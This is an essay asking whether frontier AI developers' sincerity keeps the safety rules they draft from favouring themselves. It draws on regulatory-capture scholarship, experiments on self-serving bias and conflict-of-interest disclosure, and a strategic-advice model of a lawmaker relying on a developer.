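# Is the sincerity of AI developers enough to keep the rules they design from favouring themselves?

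## What the question asks: honest motives, sound judgement and who benefits

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, write many of the rules that govern them. They publish safety policies for their own models, design the boards and trusts that can overrule their executives, and send draft laws to legislators. They do this partly because few people outside the companies know enough about the technology. Each of these tasks also creates a conflict of interest, because the companies must judge on the public's behalf while standing to gain or lose from the judgement. Many people at these companies say they are working for the public good, and there is often no reason to doubt them. The open question is how much their good faith protects everyone else.

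In a 2026 draft federal bill, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, proposed letting the government block a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). Anyone who sets such a threshold has to weigh two kinds of mistake. If it is too low, officials will hold back models that would have done no harm, and the developer will lose revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors. If it is too high, a dangerous model will get out, and most of the people it hurts will have no connection with the company. The developer probably knows more than anyone else about what its models can do, but it would also suffer most of the loss from a needless block and only part of the harm from a dangerous release.

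### Three separate claims

People arguing over a proposal like this tend to conflate three claims. The first is that the developer means well, the second is that its view of the right threshold is unbiased, and the third is that the rule it proposes does not favour the developer.

Sincerity means aiming at the public good and believing what one says. It settles the claim about motive but leaves the other two open. Suppose that the developer's staff set the threshold in good faith. They ran the safety tests themselves and trust them. They can picture in detail what a mistaken block would do: a cancelled launch, lost customers, perhaps a more careless rival taking the lead. The victims of a mistaken release are strangers whom they can't picture at all. The staff can all be honest and may still set the threshold higher than they otherwise would. This is self-serving bias, the tendency to judge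 as true or fair what benefits oneself, usually without noticing. If asked whether their interests swayed them, the staff would sincerely say no, but their answer would be weak evidence that they were unbiased.

Good motives and sound judgement together still don't guarantee that a rule won't favour the company that wrote it. Staff with no bias at all might write a rule around the tests their company already runs, because those are the tests they know. Their company would then have to change almost nothing, while every competitor had to rebuild its procedures. Legislators might also amend a balanced proposal until it suited the company. Conversely, a purely selfish firm may back exactly the rule that a disinterested expert would have chosen, because that rule happens to be profitable. So a critic can show that a rule favours the developer that wrote it without showing that the developer is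 a hypocrite, and the developer can't answer that criticism just by proving its good faith.

The maxim that no one should be a judge in their own cause depends on the same separation. James Madison, later president of the United States, gave the reason for it in *The Federalist 10* (November 1787), a newspaper essay arguing for the new US Constitution. He wrote that a man's "interest would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". Madison treated biased judgement as certain and corruption as only likely, so the maxim applies to honest judges too.

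Madison then applied the maxim to lawmaking. Many laws, he argued, are in effect judgments about the rights of large groups, and the legislators who make them are parties to the case: creditors and debtors both vote on the law of debt. He doubted that enlightened statesmen could be relied on to balance these interests for the public good. Such people "will not always be at the helm", and even when they are, the right balance often depends on remote and indirect considerations, which rarely outweigh someone's immediate interest. He added that moral and religious motives restrain people less as more of them act together, which is a concern for a company with thousands of employees. Since he thought nobody could remove the causes of the problem, he looked for ways to control its effects. This is the basic case for structural safeguards, meaning arrangements that limit self-serving outcomes whatever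 the motives of the people involved.

Madison asserted all this without measuring it, and "certainly" is a strong word for a claim about every interested judge. His remedy may also work less well for AI. He relied on a republic so large that its many competing interests would keep one another in check, but a handful of companies hold most of the relevant knowledge about AI, so there may be too few informed opponents for that.

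### Why "it benefits the developer" is too crude a test

A good rule can benefit its author, so an author's gain alone does not show that the rule favours them. A law that prevented a catastrophic AI accident would benefit the public. It would also benefit every frontier developer, since one company's disaster could turn voters against the whole industry.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, is the scholar most closely associated with asking who gains from regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argued that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which no firm has. They will often prefer barriers against new competitors to a cash subsidy, because they would have to share the cash with every newcomer it attracted.

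One of Stigler's examples comes from the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. It seems unlikely that serving a second station made a truck more damaging to the road. Stigler also compared weight limits across the states. They were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where rail journeys were longer (trucks competed less well over long distances) and where the roads were better. A public-spirited highway engineer would also have considered the quality of the roads, so even Stigler's figures leave some room for the public interest as an explanation.

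Stigler went further and argued that we should deduce a law's real purpose from its effects. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss object to this in the introduction to their edited book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). They cite the economist Roger Noll, who pointed out that all regulation redistributes income, so anyone who looks for winners is almost certain to find some. A retrospective in ProMarket, an online magazine about economics and politics, likewise puts Stigler's most famous sentence first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, as an overstatement.

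Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory, defends a milder version of it. He accepts that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still favour some firms over others, according to the economics blog Conversable Economist (2022). The United States requires drug companies to prove that new medicines are safe and effective, which large established firms can afford far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their costs drove many smaller banks out of business. We cannot tell whether either rule was good from knowing who gained by it.

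A better comparison is with the public-interest baseline, the rule that an equally informed designer with nothing to gain would choose. A rule is self-serving to the extent that it departs from this baseline in its author's favour.

Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose that a disinterested designer, with all the developer's test results, would let the government block any model with more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a mass-casualty accident within a year. The developer proposes 1 in 100. Compared with having no law, this proposal helps the public by stopping the most dangerous models, and it helps the developer by giving it a clear rule to plan around. But compared with the disinterested designer's rule, it favours the developer by letting through every model whose risk lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. Had the developer proposed 1 in 1,000, it would still have gained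 from a clear rule, without giving anyone grounds to complain.

A developer might want a looser rule because it knows something that outsiders don't, for instance that an alarming test result came from a faulty test. That preference is not bias, so the baseline is the rule that an equally informed outsider would write, rather than a worried but uninformed one.

Nobody can observe the baseline directly. Carpenter and Moss face the same difficulty, so they ask anyone who alleges capture to state a "defeasible" account of the public interest, that is, one that opponents could show to be wrong. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests one possible yardstick, the statutes that Congress has passed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency strays from its instructions, but it helps much less when a company is drafting the statute itself. In that case one has to use substitutes, such as proposals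 from experts who have no stake, the text of a bill before companies commented on it, or what a company recommended when it had less to lose. None of these is fully reliable, and an early draft of a bill, for example, may simply be a bad draft.

The baseline will often be a range of defensible rules, so one choice at the lenient end proves very little. A pattern of such choices proves more. If a developer faced ten open choices and took the option less burdensome to itself in at least nine, chance would be a poor explanation, because ten tosses of a fair coin give nine or more heads only about 1% of the time. But a developer with a consistent and honest preference for light regulation would produce the same pattern, so identifying the cause takes other evidence.

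### Heavier for rivals, or lighter than the risk

A rule can depart from the baseline in its author's favour in two opposite ways. It can impose burdens that its author bears more easily than rivals do, or duties lighter than the risk warrants.

A rule with a fixed cost burdens smaller rivals more. An audit that costs $5 million a year takes 0.05% of the revenue of a company that earns $10 billion, and a quarter of the revenue of one that earns $20 million. The larger company might well support the audit, and might prefer it to a requirement whose cost grew with its sales.

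The economist Bruce Yandle noticed this kind of support while reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s. He had expected industry to oppose costly rules, but some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of them. He named his explanation, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), after two groups that supported laws closing bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists made the public case for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

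Yandle returned to the theory sixteen years later in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), adding that bootleggers care more about the details of a rule than its principle. They would back a ban on selling alcohol on Sundays, but not a ban on drinking it. He drew several modern cases from environmental law. Standards that are stricter for new plants than for existing ones protect the companies that own the existing ones. Restrictions to protect the northern spotted owl closed more than five million acres of federal forest to loggers, and lumber prices rose sharply. The timber company Weyerhaeuser, which had restricted logging on only 320,000 acres of its own, saw its quarterly profit rise by 81%. That profit doesn't show whether the owl deserved the protection.

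The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. It accepts that many safety advocates are sincere, and that people in the industry may share their concerns, but argues that the resulting rules will burden small firms and newcomers most. The legal scholar Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, makes a similar case against laws written for particular technologies, which in his view entrench the leading companies. Both prefer less new legislation, so they have a reason to emphasise this danger. The mechanism is still plausible, and unlike in Yandle's story, a frontier AI developer can be Baptist and bootlegger at once, because its staff may sincerely fear the technology and the company may profit from a rule that reflects their fear.

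Duties that are too light work in the opposite direction. Carpenter and Moss call this "corrosive" capture, to distinguish it from the entry barriers that worried Stigler, and they think that most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has really concerned corrosion. One of their examples is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. In AI policy too, missing or weak regulation was a chief worry of the 17 experts interviewed by Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*

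One law can both shut out a large developer's competitors and let that developer escape control. It might require expensive paperwork that small companies struggle to produce, and also set the threshold for blocking a model so high that no large company need fear it. This means critics can accuse a developer of wanting to shut out competitors if it asks for strict rules, and of wanting to escape control if it asks for mild ones. Unless they say what the right rule would be, nothing the developer proposes could clear it of self-interest.

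### Does it take bad intent?

Scholars disagree about whether an industry must intend to bend the rules for the result to count as regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss say it must. They define capture as the consistent or repeated directing of regulation away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Proving capture therefore requires defending an account of the public interest, showing that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and showing that the industry deliberately caused a good part of the move. Showing that an industry benefits from a rule is "deeply insufficient", because coincidence, error or a good rule could produce the same benefit. They concede that this strict test will miss some real cases, but they consider false alarms more common, and harmful because people who see capture everywhere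 are quick to conclude that regulation should be scrapped.

On this definition, a sincere developer can't be responsible for capture, because the industry has to push policy away from the public interest "actively and knowingly". A company that honestly believes in its threshold isn't doing so knowingly, no matter how wrong the threshold may be.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak (2014) describes how an industry can get the same outcome without corruption. In 1992 a Californian, Barbara Smiley, sued Citibank over late fees on credit cards. While the case was under way, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest. That placed them under the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card business, and the Supreme Court deferred to the regulator. Kwak points out that the officials had a respectable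 argument, that sparing banks from fifty sets of state rules might make credit cheaper. He wants to explain why federal agencies so often found the banks' arguments persuasive in the years before the financial crisis.

His answer is that people are readier to believe those they identify with, look up to or know. He calls the result cultural capture. In one of his stories, staff of a new consumer protection agency visited a large financial institution in 2010. When an executive introduced himself to someone he took for one of the visitors, the person replied, "No, I'm one of you," despite working for the government agency that supervised the bank.

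Nobody in that story need be acting in bad faith. A legislator's aide might have studied with researchers at an AI company, admire them, and accept their view of a safe threshold without questioning it much. The theory is hard to test, as Kwak (2016) concedes in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, because any regulatory decision has too many possible causes. Much of his evidence comes from laboratory games in which people favoured members of their own group, a setting quite unlike a government office. Carpenter and Moss apply the same test of intent to cultural capture as to every other kind, and Kwak accepts that what he describes will not always meet it.

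For a sincere developer, this disagreement matters most for blame and remedies. Exposing executives who knowingly bent a rule, or replacing them with honest people, might fix the problem. But if honest people bent it without noticing, equally honest successors would feel the same pull. A threshold of 1 in 100 is also just as dangerous to the public whatever its author intended. So a developer can be right to reject the charge of capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense and still need to justify the baseline. It can't do that by vouching for itself, because its own judgement is in doubt. Someone without its stake must be able to see the test results and compare the threshold with them.

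## Experiments on people who try to be fair while having a stake

Madison claimed that interest biases even an honest judge. Psychologists and economists have since tested this, often by giving people a stake in a question and then rewarding them for answering it accurately. If their answers still favour their own side, dishonesty is a poor explanation, because lying would reduce their reward.

### One case file, two sides

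The best-known of these experiments is a mock lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car, in which the plaintiff is suing for $100,000. Researchers pair up participants, assign the two sides at random and give both people the same 27 pages of testimony and background. Each participant guesses what a judge who read the same file awarded, and says what settlement they would consider fair. A guess close to the judge's figure, $30,560, earns money or extra marks. The pair then have half an hour to settle. Every five minutes of delay costs each of them $5,000 in imaginary legal fees, and if they don't agree in time, the judge's award stands.

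Because participants are assigned to sides at random, plaintiffs and defendants should not differ in temperament or information. A consistent gap between their guesses must therefore come from the side they are on. A biased guess also hurts the person who makes it, because they lose the reward and may hold out for a settlement the other side will never offer.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, ran the experiment with 98 business students, whose results counted towards their grades in a negotiation class. In the 26 pairs given no special instructions, plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, and 35% of the pairs failed to settle. Across all 49 pairs, those who settled had started out $6,562 apart on average, compared with $41,800 for those who failed.

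That last comparison doesn't prove that bias caused the failures, since stubborn people might both guess wildly and refuse to settle. An overlapping team, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, had addressed this problem in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995) by varying when people learned their side. Some learned it before reading the file and others only afterwards. Those who learned it afterwards settled more often, even though they had just as much at stake once the bargaining began. Much of the bias must therefore arise while people read. Babcock and Loewenstein's review of this work, *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), likewise traces the bias to selective evaluation of information.

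In *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992) had people bargain under the threat of a strike that would cost both sides money. They found that each side's idea of a fair outcome tended to favour that side.

A small group of researchers produced most of the lawsuit studies, so the exact dollar figures deserve some caution. The basic effect looks reliable, because it has appeared in several versions of the lawsuit and in quite different experiments by other people. An AI company can't copy the version in which people learn their side late, because its staff know who employs them before they see the first test result.

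### How honest people reach a biased answer

The bias can enter the lawsuit at several points without anyone misstating a fact, and at each point the person may be doing something reasonable.

The bias can start with what people notice. In a 1954 study that Babcock and colleagues describe, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a rough football game between their universities and counted the infractions. Students from each university counted fewer infractions by their own team than the other university's students did. A plaintiff reading a case file may similarly notice the reasons why the claim is strong and pass over the rest.

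People also demand more proof of bad news. In one experiment in *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), 20 pairs of Stanford students took a supposed test of social intelligence. The researchers made up the scores, placing one student in each pair at the 80th percentile and the other at the 30th, then asked both how valid the test was. In 15 of the 20 pairs, the high scorer rated the test as more valid than the low scorer did. If both students had been equally likely to give the higher rating, this would happen in 15 or more pairs only about 2% of the time. In those 15 pairs, high scorers rated the test's validity at 4.53 out of 7 on average, and low scorers at 2.13. Including the other five pairs would have narrowed the gap.

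At an AI company, uneven standards could look like diligence, because rechecking a surprising result is good practice. But rechecking only the unwelcome results lets more dangerous models through. Suppose a safety test gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, whether a model is dangerous or safe. Staff accept any pass, but repeat the test after a fail and go by the second result. A safe model now fails only if the test errs twice, so false alarms drop from 10% to 1%. But a dangerous model has two chances to pass. It passes the first time in 10% of cases and on the repeat in another 9%, so the share of dangerous models that pass rises from 10% to 19%.

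Finally, people choose among principles of fairness. Babcock and colleagues cite a 1979 study by the psychologists David Messick and Keith Sentis, who told people that one worker had earned $25 for seven hours and asked what another should get for ten. Equal total pay would be $25, and equal hourly pay would be $35.71. People told that they had worked the ten hours themselves asked for $35.24 on average, very close to equal hourly pay. Those told that they had worked the seven hours thought $30.29 was fair for the other person, about halfway between the two rules, as one would expect if some of them favoured equal total pay.

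Both principles are respectable, so people can defend whichever one suits them without embarrassment. AI policy offers similar choices. One company may argue that every developer should have the same duties, and another that duties should grow with the size of the model. Each can find a decent argument for the principle that burdens it less.

### When an accurate private answer pays

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) tested whether people whose job is to argue for one side keep a more balanced view in private. The study put 112 people in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company that was up for sale. The agents first advised their clients on the price, then gave the experimenters a private valuation, which the instructions asked them to make as impartial as they could. Agents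 earned an extra $3 if their private valuation came within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of eight accounting and finance professors.

The sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents recognised that they were biased but underestimated the effect. They rated their own bias at 4.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. But when the researchers asked for the effect in dollars, the sellers' agents thought their role had raised their valuation by $0.89 million, and the buyers' agents thought theirs had lowered it by $0.13 million. Together, these estimates account for about $1 million of the nearly $8 million gap.

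Moore and colleagues also varied the agents' pay. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some could hope for future business from the client. The private bias did not differ significantly between these groups, and even agents on the flat fee leaned towards their clients. The researchers suggest that answering to someone with a known preference biased the agents more than the money did. In a further experiment with 112 new participants, all the agents received the flat fee and some never met their clients, but the gap between the two sides persisted ($16.5 million against $11.3 million).

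The first of these experiments had 56 agents across three pay schemes, so it could easily have missed a real effect of money. The payments were also only a few dollars, from which we can infer little about stock options worth millions. The experiment better supports the narrower conclusion that removing the financial stake does not remove the bias. An AI researcher who holds no shares in the company may still be biased in its favour when judging its safety record.

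In the team's other experiment, 139 professional auditors from a Big Four accounting firm judged five difficult cases in which accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them, and half that a potential investor had. The first group approved 29% of the company's accounts and the second 21%, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. The cases were hypothetical, unlike the real pollution reports in a later field experiment on auditors in Gujarat, India. But reading who had hired them affected the auditors' decisions even though they had good reason to be careful. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

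### Seeing bias in everyone else

Most of the evidence suggests that people can't tell when their interests are swaying them. If so, sincerity offers less protection, because even a sincere person can't correct an error they don't notice.

Steinman and colleagues (2001), in *Of principles and pens*, surveyed junior doctors at a university hospital programme about gifts and promotions from drug companies, and 105 of 117 replied. Of these, 61% said that promotions did not influence their own prescribing, but only 16% believed that other physicians were similarly unaffected. These answers are hard to reconcile, because if most of the doctors were right about themselves, most were wrong about their colleagues. The survey didn't measure anyone's prescribing, so it can't show which doctors were mistaken.

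Pronin and colleagues found the same asymmetry for a range of biases. They described eight biases in neutral language to 24 Stanford students and asked how strongly they and the average American showed each. The students rated themselves at 5.31 out of 9 and the average American at 6.75. Because students at an elite university might really be less biased than average, the researchers asked another 30 students to compare themselves with their classmates. The gap shrank to 5.05 against 5.85 and was statistically significant for only four of the eight biases. It was not significant for the bias most relevant here, letting self-interest influence one's view of the greater good.

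A survey of 76 airport travellers helps to explain the pattern. They claimed to be less prone than other travellers to biases that are hard to notice in oneself, but not to biases that become obvious afterwards, such as underestimating how long a task will take. People seem to look inward for signs of bias, find none and conclude that they are objective. But the hard-to-notice biases were also mostly the more embarrassing ones, so vanity may explain part of the result.

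Most people don't see the bias in themselves even after it is explained to them. The researchers asked 91 students to compare themselves with other Stanford students on qualities such as dependability and selfishness, and 79 rated themselves better than average. The students then read that 70% to 80% of people overrate themselves, and had a chance to revise their view. Only 19 of the 79 accepted that they had been too generous. Most stood by their ratings, and 13% thought they had been too modest. Some of these students were surely right, but it is hard to believe that nearly all of them were.

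The samples were small and mostly made up of students at one university, but the general finding has held up. Pronin (2006) reviewed further evidence and called the tendency broad and pervasive, and *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot* (2022) cites studies that found it even in children. Researchers now mostly disagree about its causes.

A 2012 study comes closer to the case of a company writing its own rules. George Loewenstein, one of the economists behind the lawsuit experiments, had heard doctors object to a hospital's new policy on conflicts of interest. His team wondered whether the objections would sound as ridiculous if they seemed to be about another profession. According to Carnegie Mellon University, where he works, the researchers found motivated bias in how people judged such policies, and the bias was stronger among financial planners. Loewenstein noted that medicine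 and finance have both generally made their own rules. He still thought professionals should help draft policies on their conflicts of interest.

More than two thirds of the junior doctors in the survey still thought it appropriate for a hospital to have rules on contact with drug companies. Some must have supported rules against an influence that they denied feeling. A developer's staff might likewise accept outside checks without having to admit that they themselves are biased.

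### Telling the audience about the conflict

Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on conflicts of interest include disclosure. The idea is that an audience that knows about an adviser's stake can discount the advice.

Daylian Cain, Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this with jars of coins in a study published in 2005. Cain's doctoral dissertation, *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the full results. The 147 participants were students. Advisers could examine each jar closely and suggested its value to estimators, who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned money for an accurate guess. One group of advisers also earned more when the estimators were accurate. The remaining advisers earned more when the estimators guessed too high, and for half of these advisers, a note in large type below the advice disclosed this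 incentive to the estimator.

| | Shared interest | Conflict, not disclosed | Conflict, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice (average jar: $18.16) | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Advice above the adviser's own private guess | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimators' average guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

Disclosing the conflict more than doubled the advisers' exaggeration. Estimators who knew about the conflict appeared to discount the advice more, but not enough to make up for this, and their guesses were further off than those of estimators who didn't know about it. Cain suggests that advisers may inflate their advice to compensate for the discounting they expect, and may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

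The jars were a slightly awkward test because people tended to undervalue them, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth than honest advice. Cain's follow-up, with 261 people, used the sale prices of local houses, which people could judge better. It also kept each adviser with the same estimator for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average, but advisers with a hidden conflict suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed conflict suggested $255,394.

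Much of this exaggeration was deliberate. The advisers were also paid for accurate private guesses, and those with a conflict guessed only slightly higher than those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The results bear most directly on advisers who know they are overstating their case. A sincere developer would knowingly exaggerate less, but admitting a commercial interest at the top of its policy paper could still ease its conscience about pressing a one-sided argument. The admission would also do little for readers. In another experiment described in the dissertation, Cain and Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after first showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. The figure pulled the students' answers towards it, and a warning that someone had chosen it to mislead them made no significant difference.

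Other laboratory studies suggest that feedback, sanctions and professional norms can prevent the perverse effects of disclosure. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. They may well be right, although Cain has a stake in defending the earlier result. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, repeated the coin-jar task with advisers who had reputations to protect. They too concluded that mandatory disclosure can make matters worse, but added that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Competition is less reassuring for a legislator seeking advice on AI, because frontier developers all have the same interest on many questions, such as how heavy their own duties should be.

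It is therefore unclear whether disclosure helps or harms on balance. Disclosure alone probably doesn't restore the advice a disinterested expert would have given.

### What reduces the bias

Babcock and colleagues report that telling people in the mock lawsuit about self-serving bias changed neither the bias nor the rate of settlement. Participants expected the other side to show the bias but seemed to think themselves immune. Paying people for accuracy still left a large bias in both the lawsuit and the company valuations. The auditors' years in the job also made no difference to their answers.

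Asking people to list the weaknesses in their own case worked much better. In the 1997 lawsuit experiment, 23 of the 49 pairs received an extra page after reading the file, which told them that disputants often overlook such weaknesses and asked them to list theirs. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, against 35% of the others. The average gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' guesses fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and legal costs fell by about half. Considering the opposite view has also reduced several other errors of judgement, including overconfidence, which gives the result some further support.

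Babcock and colleagues write that the judgements of people who did the exercise "exhibited no self-serving bias". Their figures don't quite justify this, because there were so few pairs that the data are compatible with a true gap of more than $15,000. Plaintiffs also read on the extra page that judges often award less than plaintiffs expect, and defendants read the reverse, so some people may have moved their guess in the direction suggested. Warnings alone had failed before, so writing the list probably also helped narrow the gap. A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean greater accuracy, though, because two people can agree on the wrong figure.

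The exercise would take a developer almost no effort. Before proposing that the government block only models with more than a 1 in 100 chance of causing a mass-casualty accident, staff could write down the best reasons for thinking this too lax. Good reasons might change the company's mind, and if they didn't, outsiders who could read the list would at least know what it had considered. But the students had no audience for their lists and no reason to hold back. A company that expected to publish its list might fill it with weaknesses that were easy to answer.

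### From students to expert teams

Most of these experiments lasted an hour or two, with a few dollars or some marks at stake, while a team at a frontier developer might work on a safety policy for months. Its members know the subject, have professional reputations to protect and can consult colleagues who disagree. A stubborn colleague may have the same effect as the extra page in the lawsuit, by forcing people to confront the weak points in their case. These differences could make the bias smaller than it was among the students.

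Other differences point the other way. In the lawsuit, each person faced an opponent who wanted the opposite result. Colleagues at one company may disagree about details, but they share an employer, and often a belief that the world is better off if that employer leads the field. They also weren't assigned to the company at random. People who think its safety standards are too low are less likely to join and more likely to leave, so even an entirely honest staff can lean towards the company before any bias sets in.

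Months of work also give people more time to argue themselves into a position. Moore and colleagues point out that arguments people have made before come to mind more easily when they later try to be neutral, and that people tend to adjust their beliefs to match the positions they have taken in public. A policy team that has spent a year telling legislators that a strict threshold would be ruinous may find it hard to assess that threshold afresh. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) proposes a theory of "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them. The theory fits the accounting scandals that prompted it, but because it was written to explain them, it needs testing on new cases.

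Babcock and Loewenstein found self-serving views of fairness among experienced negotiators in a field study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Those negotiators had real money and long careers at stake. But the evidence is only suggestive, because their roles weren't randomly assigned and some may have been bargaining rather than saying what they believed.

People learn from experience only if they find out when they were wrong. Babcock and colleagues remark that a litigant might have to lose many trials before blaming their own judgement rather than the judges. Developers will get even less feedback. Suppose a company releases a model with a 1 in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The company has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one. A company whose model was ten times safer would probably also go ten years without one, so the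 staff of either company would learn little from its record about whether their threshold was right.

No one appears to have published an experiment of this kind on the staff or shareholders of AI companies, so we can't infer from existing studies how large the bias is at any particular developer or whether it affects a given policy. Researchers could learn more without much difficulty. They could give employees of two developers the same safety report on an unnamed model, tell half of each group that their own company made it and the other half that the rival did, and ask whether the model was safe to release. They could then compare employees who own shares with those who don't, though people who keep their shares may have been more optimistic to begin with.

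## A worked model of a lawmaker who relies on an interested expert

The experiments show that a stake in the outcome can bias honest people, but they don't measure how much this harms someone who relies on their advice. The harm depends on how far the adviser's preferred answer is from the right one, and on how the listener responds. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied such situations with a simple model in which an expert knows something a decision-maker needs to know, but the two want somewhat different decisions.

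Suppose the decision-maker is a lawmaker choosing how strict a safety rule should be, and the expert is a frontier developer. Strictness runs from 0 to 1 on an invented scale. At 0, the government may block only models with more than a 1 in 10 chance of causing a mass-casualty accident within a year. Each increase of 0.25 lowers that threshold tenfold, so at 1 the government may block any model with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance. Only the developer knows the right strictness, *s*. The lawmaker thinks every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The developer would prefer a looser rule, with strictness *s* − *b*. In the main example *b* is 0.1, which means letting through models about two and a half times as risky as the right rule would allow.

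The public's loss is the squared distance between the actual rule and the right one. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, and a rule that is too strict does as much harm as one that is too loose by the same amount. A rule that is always wrong by 0.1 has a loss of 0.01.

A lawmaker who gets no advice should choose 0.5, the middle of the range. When a quantity is equally likely to fall anywhere in a range of width *w*, its squared distance from the middle averages *w*²/12. The full range has a width of 1, so the average loss without advice is 1/12, or about 0.083. A rule that was always wrong by about 0.289 would produce the same loss.

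### What a strategic developer can credibly say

Suppose first that the developer will say whatever gets it the rule it wants. If the lawmaker believed exact figures, a developer that knew the right strictness was 0.6 would report 0.5. The lawmaker could add 0.1 to every report, but the developer would then report 0.4. The developer can lower its report to cancel any such correction, so exact figures are never credible.

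Vague statements can be. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that an adviser in this position in effect divides the range into intervals and reveals only which interval the truth lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found mistakes in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem itself was correct.)

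With *b* at 0.1, the developer can say either "a lenient rule would do" or "this needs a strict rule". Suppose it says "lenient" whenever *s* is below some cut-off *t*. A lawmaker who hears "lenient" knows only that *s* lies between 0 and *t*, and picks the middle, *t*/2. A lawmaker who hears "strict" picks the middle of the upper interval, (1 + *t*)/2. If *s* is exactly at the cut-off, the developer must have no preference between these two rules. Otherwise it would be tempted to send the wrong message when *s* was just to one side of the cut-off. It has no preference when its favourite rule, *t* − *b*, lies halfway between the two:

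*t* − *b* = ½ × [*t*/2 + (1 + *t*)/2], which gives *t* = ½ + 2*b*.

For *b* = 0.1 the cut-off is 0.7. "Lenient" leads to a rule of 0.35 and "strict" to one of 0.85. An interval of width *w* has a loss of *w*²/12 and comes up with probability *w*, so the overall loss is (0.7³ + 0.3³)/12, or about 0.031. For any *b* that allows two messages, the loss is 1/48 + *b*².

"Lenient" covers seven tenths of the range and "strict" only three tenths, so a developer that says "strict", against its own interest, tells the lawmaker more. The lawmaker isn't fooled by either message. On average the rule is exactly as strict as it should be, and it is wrong in individual cases only because the messages are vague.

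The vagueness also hurts the developer, whose average loss, measured from its own favourite rule, is about 0.041. If it had to reveal *s* exactly, the lawmaker would choose *s* and the developer's loss would be only 0.01. Even a selfish developer would therefore gain, on average, by agreeing to let inspectors see its test results before it knew what they were.

A third message would not be credible. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) derives the condition for an expert who leans upwards. The mirror image applies to a developer who wants looser rules, so each interval must be 4*b* wider than its stricter neighbour. With *b* at 0.1, the steps are 0.4 and three intervals would need a total width of more than 1.2, but the scale has a width of only 1. Three messages are possible only if *b* is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. At 1/4, the cut-off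 reaches 1, the "strict" interval disappears and the advice carries no information. On the invented scale, a *b* of 1/4 means the developer wants a threshold of 1 in 100 when the right one is 1 in 1,000.

Even the figure of 0.031 assumes the conversation goes as well as it can. *Optimally Biased Expertise (2022)* describes how it can fail. If the decision-maker ignores all advice, the adviser has no reason to say anything useful. If the adviser then says nothing useful, the decision-maker is right to ignore the advice, so neither can fix the problem alone.

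### Letting the developer write the rule

The lawmaker could instead let the developer write the rule. The developer would choose *s* − *b*, which is always too loose by *b*, for a loss of *b*², or 0.01. (When *s* is below 0.1, this means a strictness below 0, which the model allows.) That is less than a third of the loss with strategic advice, although the developer is just as selfish. The lawmaker gives up control but benefits from everything the developer knows. Foerster and Habermacher describe this as a choice between losing information and losing control.

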